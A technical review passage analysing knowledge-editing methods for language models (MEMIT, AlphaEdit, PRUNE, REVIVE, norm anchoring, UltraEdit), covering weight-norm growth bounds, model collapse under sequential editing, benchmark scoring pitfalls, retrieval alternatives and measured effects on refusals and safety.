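| Regularises past edits | $(1+\ln n)\,r_{\max}k_{\max}/\alpha$ | logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | $r_{\max}k_{\max}/\alpha$ | constant |

After 10,000 edits, $1 + \ln n$ is only 10.2. RECT and similar methods, which shrink each update afterwards, can lower the limits but don't change how they grow with $n$.

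The linear case has a short proof. Let $H = K_0K_0^{\top}$ and $s = \sqrt{k^{\top}H^{-1}k}$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, yields

$$k^{\top}\left(kk^{\top}+H\right)^{-1} = \frac{k^{\top}H^{-1}}{1+s^2}$$

No vector grows by more than a factor of $1/\sqrt{\mu}$ under $H^{-1/2}$, so $\|H^{-1}k\| \le s/\sqrt{\mu}$. An edit of rank one has a norm equal to the product of the lengths of its two vectors, and therefore

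$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\mu}}\cdot\frac{s}{1+s^2} \le \frac{\|r\|}{2\sqrt{\mu}}$$

The last step holds because $(1-s)^2 \ge 0$ implies $s/(1+s^2) \le 1/2$. Adding up $n$ edits with the triangle inequality gives the result, which does not depend on the length of the key.

When the matrix to invert includes the past keys, its smallest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as $\alpha n$. The size of the $n$-th edit is then at most a constant divided by $n$, so the total over $n$ edits grows at most logarithmically, because $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ is at most $1+\ln n$. In the batch case, the matrices of residuals and keys each grow at most as $\sqrt n$ while the inverse shrinks as $1/n$, so their product stays bounded.

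Liu and colleagues show that the linear rate can occur. If every key is the number 1, $H = 1$, and every residual is the same number $r$, then each edit adds $r/2$ to the weight. The residual is the distance from the current output to the target, so linear growth requires a target that moves away after every edit. The feedback loop is one way this can happen. With a target fixed at 1 and a starting weight of 0, the residuals are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the weight converges to 1.

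### When the constants are not constant

The theorem treats $r_{\max}$ as fixed, but the feedback loop makes this doubtful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that the limits on residuals and keys can scale with the weights, and they use this to explain why the explosive growth they saw near collapse doesn't contradict the bounds.

That is logically correct, but it changes the growth laws. Suppose $\|r_n\|$ can be as large as $c\,\|W_{n-1}\|_F$. For an editor that ignores the past, the same proof now gives

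$$\|W_n\|_F \le \left(1+\frac{c}{2\sqrt{\mu}}\right)\|W_{n-1}\|_F$$

which permits exponential growth. For an editor that regularises past edits, the factor at step $n$ is $1+\beta/n$, with $\beta = c\,k_{\max}/\alpha$. Multiplying these factors together gives growth of order $n^{\beta}$ instead of a logarithm. With $\beta = 1$ the product is exactly $n+1$.

The batch-equivalent editor avoids this problem because it computes its keys and residuals from the original model, so later edits can't enlarge them. It avoids the problem completely only if the layers are edited independently. In standard MEMIT, each layer's targets depend on edits to the layers below, so editing in sequence no longer gives exactly the same result as editing in one batch.

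The experiments in the same paper fit this account. Under MEMIT with past edits regularised, the norm grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits. With fixed constants, the logarithmic limit rises by only 5% between 6,000 and 10,000 edits, so the constants had probably changed. An evaluator using such a bound should therefore recompute $\|r_n\|$ at every edit. The norms also oscillated strongly, especially in GPT-J, so measurements taken thousands of edits apart can mislead.

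### The floor on key variance

The other assumption, that keys vary by at least $\alpha$ in every direction, fails in the experiments. The proof of the logarithmic and constant bounds applies this minimum to the keys of the edits alone, and the keys of $n$ edits span at most $n$ directions. LLaMA3-8B's keys have 14,336 entries and the experiments stop at 10,000 edits, so at least 4,336 directions have no variance and $\alpha$ is zero throughout.

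The sampled keys in $K_0$ are also in the bracket, so they could supply a floor instead, but their contribution doesn't grow as edits accumulate. The limit on the inverse would then be $1/\mu$ at every step, and the sum for the history-regularised editor would be linear again.

An example shows that the gap is real. Let the edit keys have length 1 and be mutually perpendicular, let all residuals from the original model have length $\rho$, and let $K_0K_0^{\top} = \mu I$. No edit then disturbs the key of another, so regularising past edits makes no difference, and neither does batching. All three editors produce

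$$S_n = \frac{1}{1+\mu}\sum_j r_jk_j^{\top}, \qquad \|S_n\|_F = \frac{\rho\sqrt n}{1+\mu}$$

For all three, growth is proportional to the square root of the number of edits, until there are as many edits as dimensions. The advantage of the better editors comes from keys that overlap.

Real keys do overlap, and the measured ranking agrees with the theorem. Norms grew fastest when the editor ignored past edits and slowest when it matched the batch. Even with batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, the norm of the layer 4 matrix rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000, though the rise per thousand edits fell from 7 to 3.

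Even where the floor exists, the constant is enormous. The eigenvalues of the average of $kk^{\top}$ add up to the average squared key length, which is at most $k_{\max}^2$. With $d$ dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed $k_{\max}^2/d$, and so

$$\frac{r_{\max}k_{\max}}{\alpha} \ge d\,\frac{r_{\max}}{k_{\max}}$$

With $C = I$, a single edit that moves the longest key by the largest residual has norm $r_{\max}/k_{\max}$. In LLaMA3-8B, the "constant" limit is therefore at least the combined norm of 14,336 such edits that all point the same way. It guarantees that growth eventually stops, but it is too large to usefully bound the change after 10,000 edits.

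The floor also conflicts with the idea of editing in a null space. The growth theorem excludes an exact null space, because $\mu$ and $\alpha$ would be zero there. In a near-null space both are tiny, so the bounds are very large. With $\mu = 10^{-6}$, the linear bound allows a single edit's norm to be 500 times the length of its residual.

AlphaEdit avoids this through the size penalty in its formula. If the penalty has weight $\eta$, then $\eta I$ provides the missing floor, and the proof of the linear case gives

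$$\|\Delta W_n\|_F \le \frac{\|r_n\|}{2\sqrt{\eta}}$$

whatever the projection and whether or not the formula includes past keys. At the default weight of 1, an edit's norm is at most half the length of its residual. At $10^{-3}$ the limit is about 16 times that length, and at $10^{-5}$ it is about 158 times. This fits the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which the updates stayed bounded at the first of these weights but not at the second. The growth they saw at $10^{-5}$, by many orders of magnitude, is more than the tenfold difference between the two limits can explain, so the residuals must have been growing as well.

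## How far models degrade under mass and sequential editing

In experiments, the number of edits a model can take before it stops working has ranged from fewer than ten to more than ten thousand. Bounds on the growth of edits don't determine this number. Much of the variation comes from the editing methods and some from the tests, and a few models scored reasonably well after they had already collapsed.

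### Reading the scores

Under CounterFact's usual efficacy score, an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow passes if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". A collapsed model that outputs noise will pass about half the time, so an efficacy near 50% can mean either that half the edits survived or that the model no longer works.

The neighbourhood score helps distinguish these cases. It compares the same two answers on prompts about other institutions in Ankara, where the model should still prefer "Ankara". If the model's output no longer depends on the prompt, each record passes either the edit test or the neighbour tests but never both, so the two scores add up to 100%. (They also add up to roughly 100% for an unedited model, because it mostly prefers "Ankara" on both kinds of prompt.) If half the edits to GPT-J had been stored and nothing else had changed,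 it would keep its original neighbourhood score of 83%, and the two scores would add up to at least 133%.

Some studies count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice among all tokens. Random output almost never meets this criterion, so a collapsed model scores near zero instead of near 50%. Liu and colleagues use this criterion in their paper on sequential locate-then-edit, so their numbers aren't comparable with the usual CounterFact scores.

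Locality has a different weakness, since an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged, comes close to doing nothing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that GRACE kept 100% locality through 1,000 edits on three models, but the models answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

A low locality score is just as hard to interpret without the score from before editing. Ren and colleagues measured locality as the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. When they used AlphaEdit to add all the ZsRE facts in their test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time, locality fell from 14.26% to 8.38%, a net loss of about two fifths of the correct answers. Without the 14.26% baseline, the final score could be mistaken for a loss of nine tenths of the model's other knowledge.

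After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, only 1.31% of answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same. This is compatible with the accuracy result because most of the original answers were wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. Exact match is a strict test for answers of up to 50 tokens, but every answer matched with GRACE, so random variation between runs can't explain the low figure.

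Liu and colleagues report no locality score for the unedited model. On Qwen3-8B with CounterFact facts, their editor scored 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. They define locality as keeping the original output, so the unedited model would score 100% and the damage would be very large. If the score actually measures accuracy, as in Ren and colleagues' main tests, the unedited model could have scored close to 11%, which would mean the damage was slight.

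Reported scores for the edits themselves are often too high, and teacher forcing is only part of the reason. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tested six editors on QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to answer freely, a single edit fixed a wrong answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work. GRACE and another editor, WISE, lower that average, but even ROME reached only 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

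For every editor except GRACE, where the evaluator cut off the answer affected scores more than teacher forcing did. Older tests cut an answer off once it is as long as the correct one. On Llama-3-8B, with instructions in the prompt, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score by 8 percentage points, and letting answers run to their natural end lowered it by another 23. One edited model gave the date of April Fools' Day correctly and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Llama-3-8B is not trained to follow instructions and may ramble even without edits, so editing may not have caused all of these errors.

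### Results from before 2025

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2022, MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in one batch, which suggested that editing could scale, but two papers from 2024 made it look much riskier. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli) described a slow decline followed by a sudden one. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues) reported losses on unrelated tasks.

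Even single ROME edits sometimes destroyed a model, as *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* showed. Part of the cause turned out to be a fault in ROME's code, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli addressed in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024). The code used keys inconsistently. ROME's formula divides by $k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}$, which is always positive. If the program uses a key $\bar k$ averaged over several contexts in one place and the key $k$ from the bare prompt in another, it divides by

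$$k^{\top}C^{-1}\bar k$$

instead, which can be close to zero. With $C = I$, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.01, 1)$, the divisor is 0.01 and the edit comes out 100 times too large.

R-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, uses the same key throughout. ROME's inconsistent keys can explain some of the single-edit failures but not the collapse over many edits, because R-ROME also collapses under sequential editing.

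Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured models' general abilities over sequences of single edits. With most editing methods, Llama-2-7B kept its abilities for fewer than 20 edits, and the KN method ruined them in fewer than ten. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a relative of MEMIT), the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

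### Sequences of single edits

Newer studies have used more realistic facts and stricter scoring. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built the WikiBigEdit benchmark from changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions, and the five models they tested got about 82% of them wrong before any update. The table compares their results on one of these models with those of three other studies in which the editor applied facts one at a time.

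| Study | Model | Editor | Facts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT | WikiBigEdit | Collapse within a few hundred edits |
| *The Mirage of Model Editing* | Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | R-ROME, MEMIT | QAEdit | At most 0.2% of edited questions right after 1,000 edits |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ROME | ZsRE | 73% right after 10 edits, 2% after 50 |
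| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | ZsRE | 71% right after 500 edits, none after 1,000 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 74% right after 1,000 edits, 69% after the full set |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT, AlphaEdit | CounterFact | Both fail after about 2,000 edits |

Excluding FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, the methods tested in *The Mirage of Model Editing* had an average reliability of about 3% after 1,000 edits. The paper reports this average as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M. FT-M kept between 23% and 53% of its edits, but its locality fell to 0.4% on Llama-3-8B.

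MEMIT collapsed almost without warning in Ren and colleagues' tests. Reliability stayed between 71% and 79% from 1 to 500 edits. Locality was 11% after 500 edits, slightly higher than after the first, but by 1,000 edits both scores were zero.

Monitoring the weights might have given earlier warning. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) found that the norm of MEMIT's edited weights on Llama-2 7B rose from 122 after 100 edits to 6,307 after 500. Ma and colleagues tracked the largest singular value on the same model and saw it jump between 100 and 200 edits. Thede and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in roughly the same range, so three separate experiments agree fairly well on when MEMIT breaks this model.

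AlphaEdit lasts longest in the table, but its result depends heavily on its settings. After sequential editing of the Llama 3 model on ZsRE, Ren and colleagues measured 37% reliability with a size penalty of 1 and 67% with a penalty of 10. But the heavier penalty lowered the reliability of single edits from 87% to 65%. Both changes fit the bound on AlphaEdit's edits, which limits each one to half the length of its residual at a penalty of 1 and about a sixth at 10. Smaller edits miss their targets more often but leave more of the model intact. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability after sequential editing was close to zero with either penalty.

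The damage from AlphaEdit is also easier to see on datasets where locality starts higher. When Ren and colleagues used it to edit counterfactual Wikidata facts about popular subjects into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, locality fell from 30.19% to 1.33%, and 31% of the edits still worked. On ELKEN, a set of invented events that each involve several facts, locality fell from 56.73% to 19.96%.

### The gap between sequential and batch editing

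LLaMA3-8B-Instruct failed after about 2,000 MEMIT edits made one at a time, but it could take 10,000 made in a single batch. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on sequential edits, although it failed at about the same point.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* found the same ordering on Llama-3-8B under stricter scoring. MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch, and its reliability dropped sharply as the batches got smaller, but no batch size reached 30% for 1,000 edits. When each edit had a fresh copy of the model, MEMIT fixed 65% of the questions. Its reliability with a large batch is therefore less than half of its reliability with single edits, at least on QAEdit, where an answer has to be right to the end. CounterFact's success rate requires only that the new answer be the model's top choice, which may be why batch editing looks much better on it.

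In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers split 100 facts into five groups of 20 and edited the groups in turn with MEMIT. The first group's edits worked well initially but became much less reliable as later groups were added. Each new group was also edited less successfully than the one before. A model can thus lose earlier edits after only a few updates, long before its general abilities fail.

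Batching doesn't help every method. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and much worse with larger batches. It trains on the average error over the batch, so it can fail to learn some of the facts, whereas MEMIT finds a target for each fact before combining the targets.

Thede and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 on WikiBigEdit. The adapters worked well for about the first 100,000 facts, hundreds of times more than ROME or MEMIT could handle. Accuracy then declined to or below its starting level, particularly on locality and on questions that combine two facts. But the adapters were trained in only eight rounds, each on between 27,000 and 122,000 questions. The comparison suggests that anyone judging an edited model should consider how many separate updates it received as well as how many facts. Partly averaging each round's adapter with the earlier ones kept performance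 steady through all eight rounds.

### Retrieval as a comparison

A developer who only wants a model to give up-to-date answers may not need to edit it. Retrieval stores the new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. In Thede and colleagues' tests, a simple version that fetched the two closest entries was nearly perfect on the stored questions, 79% accurate on rephrased ones and 66% accurate on ones written in the voice of a character, such as a detective or a pirate. Answering took at most twice as long.

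The system did badly on questions that combine two facts. One such question is who makes the product that podcasts are named after. The store records that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but the question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar text easily misses the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions. When it did find both, the models still often failed to combine them.

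Ren and colleagues tested a retrieval method called SCR, which selects relevant stored facts before answering. It scored higher than every weight editor they tested under sequential editing, averaged over their four measures. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ZsRE, SCR answered 84% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 69% for AlphaEdit. Its locality was 16.03%, slightly above the unedited model's.

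Retrieval did not score best on every measure. After one edit to Qwen3-14B, reliability was 68% with ROME and 49% with SCR. Like IKE, which also puts new facts into the prompt, retrieval has side effects even though it changes no weights. After sequential updates, only 46% of SCR's answers to unrelated questions were identical to the original ones. On the counterfactual Wikidata facts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's locality fell from 29.68% to 11.63% with SCR, perhaps because the system put irrelevant facts into the prompt.

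For some safety purposes, retrieval cannot replace weight editing. A store of extra text does not remove dangerous knowledge from weights that other people can download, because anyone can run the model without the store.

### Reasoning and larger models

Long chains of reasoning give an edit more chances to cause errors. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

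| Editor | Average before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 53.5% | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 53.5% | 50.7% | 0% |
| RECT | 53.5% | 45.1% | 0.03% |
| MEND | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |

The figure for RECT after 10 edits may be too low. RECT's score on the AMC set is 33.02%, about half the scores for ROME and AlphaEdit and identical to RECT's score on another set. If the AMC score is a copying error, RECT hardly harmed the model in 10 edits. RECT's collapse by 100 edits doesn't depend on that score.

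AlphaEdit's result is encouraging, but 100 edits is a short sequence. MEMIT still seemed to work on a related model after 500 edits and was useless by 1,000. The same model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 28.79% to 24.75% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. Guessing gives 25% because each question has four options, so the model had very little measurable ability to lose. The drop amounts to only eight of the test's 198 questions and could easily be chance.

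Accuracy on mathematics also doesn't measure errors in reasoning about the edited facts. In one case, the edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, from Oedipus to the Frankish king Dagobert. The edited model first answered Dagobert, then retracted that answer and concluded after several more steps that the father was Clovis I. Along the way, it invented a family history that made Eteocles a Frank, probably because the edit had activated Frankish history instead of Greek myth. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted this edit as a success.

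None of these studies edits a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they leave open how much damage the same methods would do in frontier models. Ren and colleagues found the usual collapse in Qwen3-14B, which answered less than 0.1% of the edited questions correctly after sequential editing with ROME or RECT. Li and colleagues compared Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost their abilities more slowly under ROME, but size seemed to make no difference under MEMIT. Larger models may tolerate more edits, but this evidence is too mixed to estimate how many more. The studies also don't test agents on tasks that take hours, where one wrong step can affect everything that follows.

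### Refusals, honesty and other conduct

A safety case often depends most on whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests and tells the truth. There is little evidence on this. Suresh and Hariharan found that refusals got worse after many AlphaEdit edits, but most editing papers don't test refusals.

Li and colleagues measured safety with two benchmarks. In TruthfulQA, the model chooses between a true answer and common misconceptions, and in ToxiGen it classifies statements as toxic or harmless. They conclude that even dozens of edits can weaken safety. Yet many scores improved at 100 edits, which they attribute to the disruption of the model. Guessing scores about 50% on ToxiGen, so a model that started below that can score higher if editing reduces it to guessing. Neither benchmark directly measures how the model responds to harmful requests.

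The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a model produces a harmful response. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports seven such rates for Llama-2 before and after editing with ROME. Four rose, with the largest rise from 32% to 44%, and three fell, with the largest fall from 49% to 24%. The average fell only slightly, from 36% to 34%. An evaluator who used only one of these test sets could have concluded that editing roughly halved the attack success rate or raised it by more than a third.

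Edits that don't concern facts can also affect safety. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) describes an edit to LLaMA2-7B-Chat meant to change only its conversational style. The edit raised the unsafe score on harmful prompts from 0.02 to 0.04 and the toxicity score from 0.10 to 0.20, and it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3 to 4 points. By comparison, an edit meant to remove refusals raised the unsafe score to 0.53. The style edit left refusals almost intact, and the 0.02 rise in its unsafe score may come from only a few prompts.

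All these tests check for changes that somebody thought of in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no predefined list. The original and changed models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference in behaviour. Another model then scores new answers on how well they fit the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote them. The method keeps the difference only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

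They applied this to a model before and after knowledge editing, and to Llama-3.1-8B before and after retraining on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1.

| Prompts | Differences proposed | Confirmed after knowledge editing | Confirmed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 108 |
| BOLD (prompts that invite stereotypes) | 50 | 37 | 25 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 13 |

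Retraining changed far more on the personality prompts, as expected from a much broader intervention, but knowledge editing produced more confirmed differences on BOLD. Confirmed differences are not necessarily harmful, and most were subtle. On average, the scores correctly ranked an answer from the edited model and one from the original 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pope and colleagues also found that the edited model's longer answers drifted in topic and in their treatment of ethical questions, while tests that scored a single token showed almost no change. A refusal test that scores an answer only up to "I can't help with that" would miss this drift.

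## Choosing an editor that limits accumulated change

There are several remedies for the collapse that repeated editing can cause. Some alter an update after the editor has computed it, others limit the editor's target, and one recomputes the whole sequence of edits as a single batch. These remedies limit different quantities, and limiting one can leave the others free to grow.

### Shrinking the update afterwards

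RECT, which Gu, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets the small entries of each update to zero and keeps the rest. This can't raise the update's Frobenius norm, but it can raise the disturbance to ordinary text. Take a matrix with one output and two inputs that usually rise and fall together:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^{\ast} = (0.28,\ 0.1), \qquad r = 1$$

ROME's update is $(5, -4)$. On ordinary keys the two entries largely cancel, and the average squared change is 5. Setting the $-4$ to zero lowers the norm from 6.4 to 5, but raises the average squared change to 25 and makes the edit overshoot its target by 40%. Dropping small entries from a matrix with millions of entries probably does less harm, but the example shows that reducing an update's norm can increase the change on ordinary keys.

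PRUNE, the method of Ma and colleagues, works on the accumulated change $S_n$. It computes the SVD of $S_n$ and compares each singular value with $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value of the original matrix. Values up to $\sigma_{\max}$ stay as they are, and any larger value $\hat\sigma$ becomes

$$\sigma_{\max} + \log_\alpha\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

where the base $\alpha$ sets the strength of the restraint. After 200 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-2 7B, the largest singular value of $S_n$ was 935. If $\sigma_{\max}$ were 20 and the logarithm natural, PRUNE would cut that to 23.8.

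The logarithm turns even exponential growth into linear growth, but PRUNE still permits a change as large as $\sigma_{\max}$ in every direction at once. It shrinks all the large singular values only if the logarithm's base $\alpha$ satisfies $\sigma_{\max}\ln\alpha \ge 1$. With $\sigma_{\max} = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.2$, a singular value of 4 would rise to 5.8.

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE once, after the last edit. Every search for target values therefore ran on an unrestrained model, so PRUNE did not limit the feedback between growing weights and growing targets during editing. The table gives their results, in percentages, for ROME on LLaMA-2 7B with edits that change the definitions of concepts.

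| Edits | Efficacy, ROME | Efficacy, with PRUNE | Locality, ROME | Locality, with PRUNE | Question answering, ROME | Question answering, with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2 | 75.7 | 35.7 | 71.7 | 6.5 | 23.4 |
| 50 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 46.2 | 5.7 | 64.1 | 0.8 | 21.5 |
| 200 | 10.1 | 35.8 | 5.3 | 46.7 | 0 | 22.2 |

With PRUNE, question answering barely changed between 20 and 200 edits, while efficacy fell by half, so PRUNE seems to protect old abilities better than it protects the edits. Natural language inference scored between 46% and 53% from 50 edits on, but this is about what guessing would score on a test with two possible answers, so the scores overstate how well that ability was preserved.

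### Keeping edits out of the dominant directions

REVIVE, from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, restricts where an update can act. It takes the leading components of the original matrix, just enough of them for their singular values to add up to a chosen share of the total. Let $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the output and input directions of these $k$ components. The method expands each update in the singular directions of $W$ and deletes every term that involves a protected direction on either side, which amounts to

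$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top})$$

The edited matrix still maps every protected input direction $v_i$ to exactly $\sigma_iu_i$ after any number of edits, provided the filter keeps using the directions of the original matrix. The filter only removes parts of an update, so it cannot increase either of the update's norms.

However, the filter does not limit growth in the remaining directions. Let $W$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and protect the first component. Later edits may raise the second entry to 1,000. The key $(1, 0)$ still gives $(10, 0)$, but the output for $(1, 0.1)$ goes from $(10, 0.1)$ to $(10, 100)$. The filter also removes the part of the intended edit in protected directions, so a filtered edit generally misses its target by some amount.

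The main test inserted 10,000 facts into each model in 100 rounds of 100. On ZsRE with LLaMA3, MEMIT with REVIVE reached 83.45% efficacy, whereas MEMIT alone degraded rapidly. Another run went up to 20,000 edits. Adding REVIVE to NSE, an editor that changes selected neurons, moderately lowered the neighbourhood score. The lower score may not mean more damage, since an editor can also score higher by storing fewer facts.

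### Limiting norms

ENCORE, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the norm of each update. According to the norm-anchor paper by Liu and colleagues, it ends the search for a target value early and adds a Frobenius-norm penalty to MEMIT. A penalty $\eta\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ changes MEMIT's formula to

$$\Delta W = RK_1^{\top}\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top} + \eta I\right)^{-1}$$

The norm of a single edit is then at most $\|r\|/(2\sqrt{\eta})$, as with AlphaEdit's size penalty. This bound grows with the norm of the residual $r$, so the penalty slows the feedback loop but does not stop it.

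ENCORE still lasted much longer than plain MEMIT. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, its efficacy was 92.0% and its generality 84.4%. On WikiBigEdit, with one fact per update, it collapsed at around 25,000 edits, and after 32,541 edits the model answered only 4.8% of the edited questions correctly.

Norm-anchor scaling, Liu and colleagues' own method, limits the target value instead. Before each edit, one extra line of code rescales the solved value $\hat v$ to a fixed length $\tau$:

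$$v_{\text{new}} = \tau\,\frac{\hat v}{\|\hat v\|}$$

The length comes from trial edits on 1,000 random facts, each made to the unedited model. It was about 5.3 for Llama-3 8B and 63 for GPT-J.

Part of the resulting guarantee needs no empirical fit. For ROME, each edit adds $(\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2)/q$ to the average squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text, where $q = k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}$. With anchoring the numerator can't exceed $\tau^2$, so after $n$ edits

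$$\mathbb{E}\|W_nk\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\|W_0k\|^2 + \frac{n\,\tau^2}{q_{\min}}$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest $q$ among the edited keys. The typical output can therefore grow no faster than the square root of the number of edits, which rules out the exponential growth that unanchored values allow.

Liu and colleagues go further and derive a constant limit on the size of the matrix. They use the measured relation between that size and the length of the old values. Once the matrix has grown, the old values are longer than $\tau$, and each new edit shrinks the matrix again. The limit requires edited keys that overlap with earlier ones. If the keys were all perpendicular, the old values would keep their original length, and square-root growth could continue until the edits had used up every dimension.

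They define collapse as the first checkpoint at which the harmonic mean of efficacy, generality and neighbourhood score on CounterFact is 60 or less.

| Editor | Llama-3, alone | Llama-3, anchored | GPT-J, alone | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none by 20,877 | 17,000 | none by 20,877 |

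The paper's most prominent result, a usable horizon more than four times longer, is the average for Llama-3. On GPT-J, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2. AlphaEdit's gain there could be larger, because the experiment ran out of facts to edit before the anchored model collapsed.

Anchoring doesn't seem to work by weakening each edit. In 1,000 single edits to Llama-3, the combined score was slightly higher with anchoring, rising from 88.5 to 89.2 for MEMIT and from 88.0 to 89.4 for AlphaEdit. Among the quarter of edits that anchoring shortened most, MEMIT's score fell by about one point.

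Side effects still build up while the norm stays under control. A fixed length limits how far the output can move, but not its direction. Llama-3's neighbourhood score was 89.8% before editing. With AlphaEdit and anchoring, it fell to 64.6% after 10,000 CounterFact edits and 60.4% after all 20,877, even though 98% of the edits worked. The order of edits also still mattered for MEMIT. After 1,000 anchored edits, the combined score was 80.3 in the default order and 68.6 when the largest edits came first.

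### Normalising with running statistics

UltraEdit and RLEdit replace the search for a target value with a single gradient. For each fact they take the key $k$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They standardise both entry by entry, using means and standard deviations that they update throughout the sequence. For the gradient,

$$\tilde g = \frac{g - m}{s}$$

UltraEdit uses $-\tilde g$, scaled by the squared length of the standardised key, as the requested change in the output. RLEdit first passes the standardised vectors through a network trained in advance. With the requested changes as the columns of $V$ and the keys as the columns of $K$, the update is

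$$\Delta W = VK^{\top}\left(KK^{\top}+\eta I\right)^{-1}$$

Its norm is at most $\|V\|_F/(2\sqrt\eta)$, by the same argument as for a size penalty, but $V$ is different. If the model's gradients gradually become ten times larger, $s$ grows too, so the requested changes stay about the same size.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses why this works. It treats $m$ and $s$ as running estimates of a gradient distribution that shifts as the weights change. More edits make these estimates more accurate, which keeps the updates bounded and so limits how far the distribution can shift before the next step.

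The proof assumes that the shift in the mean at step $j$ shrinks faster than $1/j$, which means the distribution must eventually settle. The theorem then bounds the expected squared norm of each update by a constant. This bound is too weak to justify the assumption because it allows a constant shift at every step.

Since the true distribution is unobservable, Ma and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring how much the running estimates changed from step to step. These changes decayed, but a running average changes less as data accumulate, almost regardless of the data. If the true mean jumped between 1 and −1 at every step, the running mean would still change by only about $1/j$ at step $j$.

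The theorem also concerns individual updates, not their sum. Under it, the updates for unrelated edits become orthogonal on average, and Ma and colleagues measured cosines close to zero between consecutive updates. But near-orthogonality between consecutive updates isn't enough to bound $S_n$, because even a slight average overlap between all pairs eventually makes the sum grow linearly.

In one ablation, removing the normalisation from StableEdit, the paper's refinement of UltraEdit, lowered efficacy on WikiBigEdit with Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.1%. The paper describes this as a collapse, but the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its generality and locality were within 0.03 points of those of the model edited without normalisation. Without normalisation, the editor had evidently changed almost nothing. In this test, normalisation therefore helped by making the updates large enough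 to work, rather than by preventing damage from updates that were already large enough.

StableEdit adds two steps. It makes some warm-up edits so that the statistics are reliable when the real sequence begins, and it rescales gradients with their full covariance instead of treating each entry separately. In the same ablation, leaving out the warm-up lowered efficacy by 1.9 points, and leaving out the full covariance lowered it by 3.8.

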